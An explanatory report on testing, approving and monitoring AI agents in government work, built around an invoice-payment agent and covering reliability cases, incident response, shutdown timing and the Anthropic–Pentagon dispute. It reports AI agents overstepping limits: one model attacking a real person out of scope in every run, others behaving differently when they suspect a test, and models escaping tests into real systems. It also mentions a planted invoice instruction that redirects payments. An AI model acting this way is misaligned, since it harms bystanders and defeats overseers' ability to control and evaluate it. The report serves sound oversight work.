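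An agent can correctly say that an action would break its rules and still take that action during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes on the task, suggesting that the person it was about to attack was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When asked, the model usually agreed, given enough of this information, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. Of the seven models they compared, six often attacked in situations where the models themselves said an attack would do harm. An agent's correct answers to a questionnaire about office policy are therefore weak evidence that it will follow the policy halfway through a long job.

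Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. This may be unfair to a model that was right, but the advice is sensible because some models make the same claim in real use, and Mythos 5's mistake affected real people.

A model has fewer reasons to suspect a test in shadow mode because the inputs are real, so an office can use shadow runs to check its other tests. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of shadow runs but 0.2 percent of synthetic runs of the same kind, it may be recognising the synthetic runs as tests, or those runs may be easier. Either way, the office shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

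### A test plan for an invoice agent

Suppose a federal finance office pays 1,000 invoices a day and wants an agent to prepare the payments. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and proposes an amount. A policy gate checks the proposal and a certifying officer approves it. The office's workload rises to 2,500 invoices a day at the end of the federal fiscal year on 30 September, so the test plan has to include September.

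| Stage | What the office runs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, May | 6,000 invoices from the past year, with records restored to their original dates | Wrong amounts and wrong suppliers |
| Synthetic data, June | 400 made-up invoices, including false bank details and one bill under two numbers | Errors that are rare in the archive |
| Fault injection, July | 500 runs with lost or shortened replies, at the September workload | Duplicate payments at a test bank |
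| Shadow mode, August and September | About 40,000 live invoices, a random share of those that arrive | Disagreements with staff |
| Live release, October to December | 1 percent of invoices for 30 working days, then 5 percent for another 30 | Complaints, returned payments and errors that reviewers miss |

Before starting, the office fixes the model version in its contract and writes down where each stage differs from real use. Replay, for example, involves no other agents or staff. From July, the office also runs the agent that answers suppliers' emails, because both agents use the same records.

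In replay, the agent gets 60 of the 6,000 invoices wrong, or 1 percent. In shadow mode, it disagrees with staff on 1,200 of the 40,000. Specialists side with staff on 1,040 of these and with the agent on 160, which gives the agent an error rate of 2.6 percent. The office shouldn't average the two rates, because the difference between them suggests that replay didn't match some condition of real use.

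Sorting the errors by document type reveals the cause. The 40,000 invoices include 2,000 credit notes, which reduce what the office owes, and the agent got 600 of them wrong by treating them as bills. The archive had no credit notes because clerks file them separately. On the other 38,000 documents, the agent made 440 errors, and that rate of about 1.2 percent is much closer to the replay result. The office writes a rule that sends every credit note to a person.

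The specialists also check 500 cases in which the agent and staff agreed, and find no errors. Up to 0.6 percent of the 38,800 such cases, or about 230, could still be wrong.

For the live release, software picks the invoices at random from those under $10,000, and the office holds each payment for three days. The office also plants some wrong proposals to measure what share the reviewers catch. The release covers 1,800 invoices, so at an error rate of 1.2 percent, about 22 proposals will be wrong. If the reviewers catch 80 percent of these, four or five will get past them, and staff will have another chance to stop those during the hold.

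The live release runs in the quiet months after the year-end rush, so no reviewer will have checked the agent's proposals at 2,500 invoices a day. The office can test reviewers at that volume in December by giving them a day of September's recorded invoices, with the agent's proposals attached and some errors planted in them, and counting how many of the errors they catch.

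## Deciding whether to deploy, and keeping the decision current

After its trials, the finance office has results from several stages of testing, each of which left out some condition of real use. An official has to decide whether these results justify deploying the agent, and decide again whenever something changes. Both decisions are easier if the office has written down why it trusts the agent and what would end that trust.

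### A reliability case for one agent

A reliability case is a written argument that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. It includes the evidence for the argument and the conditions under which it expires. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written similar documents, called safety cases. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving an AI system more autonomy, and they fill one in for self-driving cars. The table below adapts their headings to the invoice agent, with invented entries.

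| Part of the case | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Propose the supplier and amount for each payment |
| Envelope | Invoices under $10,000, no credit notes, at most 2,500 a day, one fixed model version, and a certifying officer who approves every payment |
| Failure definition | Money leaves the office in the wrong amount, to the wrong supplier or twice |
| Claim | At most 1 percent of invoices end in a failure, and no payment goes to an account outside the supplier register |
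| Evidence | 38,000 invoices in shadow mode, 500 fault-injection runs, 100 planted errors and a review of the policy gate's code |
| Residual risk | Up to ten wrong payments on an ordinary day, which the head of the office accepts in writing |
| Monitoring | Specialists check 500 random payments a month |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools or reviewing staff change, or if a monthly check finds ten errors |

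Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls are applied. In shadow mode the agent got about 1.2 percent of invoices wrong, and reviewers caught 80 of the 100 planted errors, so about 0.23 percent of invoices would be wrong and get past review. The specialists' sample also could not rule out that the agent and the staff had made the same mistake on up to another 0.6 percent, and reviewers would probably miss those too. The total is about 0.85 percent, which the office rounds up to 1 percent. If the office had assumed that reviewers catch 80 percent of every kind of error, its estimate would have been 0.35 percent.

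The second half of the claim, about accounts outside the register, rests on the policy gate's code because no number of trials could support an absolute "no".

A reliability case can also become paperwork that nobody believes or reads. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had left many of the listed hazards unresolved. An office can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to argue against the case, and by writing down before each test which result would count against the agent.

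### When the evidence expires

Pan and colleagues' rule is that any change calls for new tests of the affected parts, but the rule doesn't specify how much to test. That depends on how far the effects of the change can spread.

| Change | Example of what can go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent makes errors on invoices that it used to get right | Everything except the tests of ordinary code |
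| New wording in the prompt | A new rule about freight makes the agent add the charge twice | Old cases with both wordings, plus new cases about freight |
| New or altered tool | A renamed field makes the agent read the order date as the delivery date | Every task that uses the tool, including runs in which it fails |
| New documents in the store | A search returns last year's contract | A fixed set of test questions every night |
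| Fewer reviewers | Staff approve proposals without opening the files | The planted errors |

Before switching to a new model, the office should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the errors one by one. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 6,000 archived invoices wrong and the new one gets 55 wrong. If only 15 of those errors are the same, the new version fails on 40 invoices that the old one handled correctly, and any rules the office wrote to catch the old errors may miss them. Some errors differ between runs by chance, and the office can see how many by running the old version twice.

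Documents are harder to manage because an office adds them every day and can't repeat its trials that often. It can instead keep sentinel cases, which are questions with known answers that it asks the agent repeatedly. If a batch of new documents breaks 3 percent of the agent's tasks, 200 representative sentinel cases have a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one that fails, but the chance is only 18 percent if the batch breaks one task in 1,000.

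The risk from small changes also adds up. If each rewording of the prompt has a 2 percent chance of introducing a fault that the re-test misses, 20 rewordings have a 33 percent chance of introducing at least one such fault. This is a reason to give the case a fixed expiry date even when no single change seems to justify a full re-test.

### What US agencies must do before deployment

Federal agencies already need an authority to operate for their information systems. This is a senior official's signed decision to accept the security risk of running a system. Assessors first check the system against controls from a NIST catalogue, such as rules for passwords, logs and backups. The decision traditionally lasted three years, but an agency can use continuous monitoring instead of a fixed term. Significant changes to the system can require a new decision.

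An authority to operate covers security but not accuracy, and the control catalogue predates agents. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue with overlays, each of which adds, removes or adjusts controls for one kind of system. Its August 2025 proposal included one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. NIST began a separate initiative on agent standards in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury points out that such work isn't binding but often shapes what buyers demand from suppliers.

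The main civilian rules on AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agent that decides benefit claims would qualify, but the invoice agent probably wouldn't.

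An agency has to test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026, and must stop using systems that don't comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, so an agency can follow every practice and still deploy an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time if its officials consider that acceptable.

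National security systems are exempt. Federal law defines these to include systems that hold classified information, command military forces or form part of a weapon. The exemption therefore covers many of the agents whose failures could be most severe, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. The Pentagon's routine business systems for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel are not exempt unless they are classified.

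NIST's TEVV-Athlon could help an agency produce the evidence these rules call for. NIST describes it as a set of "events" and tools that produce data about the concepts an organisation wants to measure. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages as setting objectives, building evaluations for the context, taking measurements and questioning the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, and no agency has to use it.

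Canada ties approval more closely to the severity of a system's effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, sorts systems that make or support administrative decisions into four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent ones. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. A department's most senior official must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. OMB's memorandum has a single threshold, so a system used for housing loans and one used at a dam can fall under the same list of practices.

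Canadian departments must also update their published assessment when a system's function or scope changes. That wording fits conventional software better than agents, because a supplier's new model can change the errors an agent makes without changing its function or scope.

### Counting failures and use

After approval, an agency learns about failures from complaints, audits and its own logs. These sources show what can go wrong, but an agency can't calculate a failure rate from them unless it also records how much the agent was used. Pan and colleagues show the difference with self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The table counts disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode.

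| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove much further than the others. Public lists of AI incidents count failures but not how much the systems were used. The reported figures for GenAI.mil include 1.1 million runs but not how many of them failed.

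Even a falling rate may not show improvement. Waymo's fell by about 2 percent a month, but its monthly counts varied more than chance would explain, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise's rate fell by 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by 14 percent, and both trends remained after the same correction.

A disengagement isn't a crash, and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. The finance office would have a similar problem if it counted only the proposals its reviewers reject. As reviewers got tired, they would reject fewer, and the agent would seem to improve. The office therefore needs the monthly check of randomly chosen payments, including approved ones.

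That check is also slow to detect a rise in the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the specialists would find an average of five errors in 500 payments, and an alarm set at ten errors would go off by chance in about 3 percent of months. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have a 54 percent chance of going off in the first month and a 90 percent chance of going off at least once within three months. Checking more payments would shorten the delay but take more staff time.

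Engineers call the full cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure with its severity, the model version and the trajectory. They look for the cause, make a repair and compare the failure rates before and after. Pan and colleagues count rewording a prompt, retraining a model or tightening a gate as a repair.

Offices tend to declare a repair successful too soon. Suppose the agent sent 12 duplicate payments in its first 60,000 and, after a repair, 3 in the next 30,000. The rate halved, but even if the repair did nothing and each of the 15 duplicates was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 90,000 payments, there was a 21 percent chance that three or fewer would come after the repair. Had there been 12 duplicates before the repair and none after, the corresponding chance would be less than 1 percent.

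### Incidents and shutdown

Some failures need a response within minutes. In October 2026, after AI companies' models had escaped from tests and broken into real systems, US agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten practices in five stages:

- Prepare: (1) technical controls and (2) an organisation and staff ready to respond.
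- Detect: (3) monitoring for unexpected activity and (4) checks on the monitors themselves.
- Respond: (5) collecting evidence and (6) shutting down unwanted activity.
- Recover: (7) verifying and strengthening containment before restarting.
- Report: (8) coordinating with affected parties, (9) notifying the government and (10) informing the public.

The practices are voluntary and are aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. Several carry over directly to a government agency. For example, the document advises designers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and organisations to run drills and set up a way for outsiders to report harm.

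Its central definition carries over less well. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action caused by a hidden instruction in an invoice counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition even if the money goes to a thief. An accidental misreading of an amount would usually fall outside it too. An agency that logged only control incidents would miss most of its wrong payments, so it should record errors, attacks and control incidents separately. It should also record near-misses, such as an attempt to pay an unlisted account that the gate blocks.

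*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month that leading developers did almost exactly this because of the volume of data. The warning is sound, given how often similar models fail together, but people can't read all the data either. Fixed rules can cover the clearest violations, and people can read a random sample of the rest along with everything the AI monitor flags. Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. An agency should name those executives before an incident occurs.

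OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast, but it covers only the last part of the delay. If an agent takes r harmful actions a minute, the number it takes before it stops is

N = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop)

Suppose the invoice agent starts sending five wrong payments a minute. Staff notice after 40 minutes, take five minutes to decide what to do, and stop the agent in 35 seconds. By then it has sent about 228 wrong payments, only about three of them in the final 35 seconds. An automatic rule that halts payments after the tenth mismatch would prevent far more wrong payments than a faster off switch.

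Stopping a model's output doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent, so the office also has to withdraw the agent's credentials at the gate and freeze any payments still in their holding period. It then needs staff who can process invoices by hand, or an earlier version of the agent to go back to if the supplier still offers the old model. A timed drill would show how long each step takes.

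How responsibility is divided among the organisations involved is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists coordination among developers, deployers and users as work still to do, as well as an update of NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents. Until that work is done, an agency's contract should state how quickly the supplier must report a fault and who may read the logs.

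### The dispute over pace

Officials disagree about how much of this work should come before deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* takes the cautious position that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued this joint guidance in May 2026. Its reasons include that standards and security tools are immature, that complex systems can fail in unforeseen ways, and that models may change their behaviour during evaluation. It recommends extending an agent's access and autonomy in steps, and reducing them after failures.

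The guidance isn't entirely consistent with its own limit to low-risk tasks. It recommends that several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", which a low-risk task shouldn't include. It also acknowledges that agents increasingly work in defence and critical infrastructure. The limit is therefore best read as advice about where to start, and the controls as meant for organisations that go further.

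US defence leaders worry more about delay. In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, and called for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Army officials make a narrower argument about network defence, where attacks can spread faster than people can respond. The Pentagon is on both sides of this dispute, because one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, co-wrote the joint guidance.

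The cyber agencies compare using an agent with safer ways of doing the work, and even suggest that an organisation might drop a low-value process instead of automating it. Hegseth compares it with facing an adversary who already has an agent. Each comparison can be right for some tasks. An adversary gains nothing if the Pentagon takes another three months to automate its award submissions, but may gain a great deal from slow network defence.

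For a single agent, the trade-off can be put in a formula. Let b be its monthly benefit, ℓ the monthly loss from its failures, and ℓ′ the lower loss after m months of further testing and repair. If the office will use the agent for H months after the tests, waiting is better when

H(ℓ − ℓ′) > m(b − ℓ)

Suppose an agent brings in $100,000 a month in benefits and causes $40,000 a month in losses, and three months of testing before deployment would cut those losses to $10,000 a month. Waiting costs $180,000 in lost net benefit. The testing saves $360,000 if the agent then runs for a year, but only $120,000 if a new model replaces it after four months. Rapid replacement therefore weakens the argument for long tests, which helps the defence leaders' position.

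The formula is much less useful for severe failures because nobody knows the expected loss. If a leak would cost $500 million and its monthly chance is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the expected monthly loss is between $500 and $50,000. Each side can choose a figure that supports its view. The cyber agencies have the better argument for these failures, since waiting too long loses some months of benefit, while the harm from deploying too early may be permanent. Deploying quickly can still be the better choice if delay could cause deaths, but its advocates should then say for which task it is better and by how much.

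A 30-day schedule leaves time for some testing. Checking 3,000 replayed cases at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or about a month for two people. But the schedule is too short for the two months of shadow mode in the invoice agent's plan. An agency on such a schedule could release the new model first for tasks whose errors are easy to correct, and keep the old one for the rest until the shadow runs are complete.

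### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its model. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts must permit any lawful use. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop these prohibitions on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk.

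Only one of Anthropic's two objections was about reliability. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers AI not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. The company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and no test result would resolve that objection.

The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its argument is about who has authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also raised a reliability concern, that Anthropic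 might change the model or its guardrails and make it stop working during an operation. It cited as evidence an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief, and the courts have split on them. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco set one aside, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the legal definition "turns on what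 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

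The September ruling depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk", so it didn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. But the majority's answer to Anthropic's point about the kill switch matters to any agency that buys a model. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". So fixing the model version removes the risk of a sudden change only until the next upgrade. A model that refuses a lawful order halfway through an operation has failed under the Pentagon's definition, even if its supplier considers the refusal correct. Testers can count such refusals before each upgrade, as they count other failures.

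Neither the supplier nor the military could judge reliability well alone. The supplier knows how it trained the model and which faults its own tests found, but it can't see the classified conditions of use. The military knows those conditions but not how the model was trained. Knowing that a use is lawful doesn't help either, because a lawful use can lie far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a fair objection to letting the supplier veto a use, but not to letting it warn about one. A contract could require the supplier to state what it has tested and where it expects failures, and let the military go beyond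 those limits only with its own evidence and an official's signature.

Suppliers will give such warnings only if they can do so safely. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company in that position has a reason to keep quiet about uses it thinks its model is unfit for, and the official who signs the reliability case would then lack some of the most important evidence.
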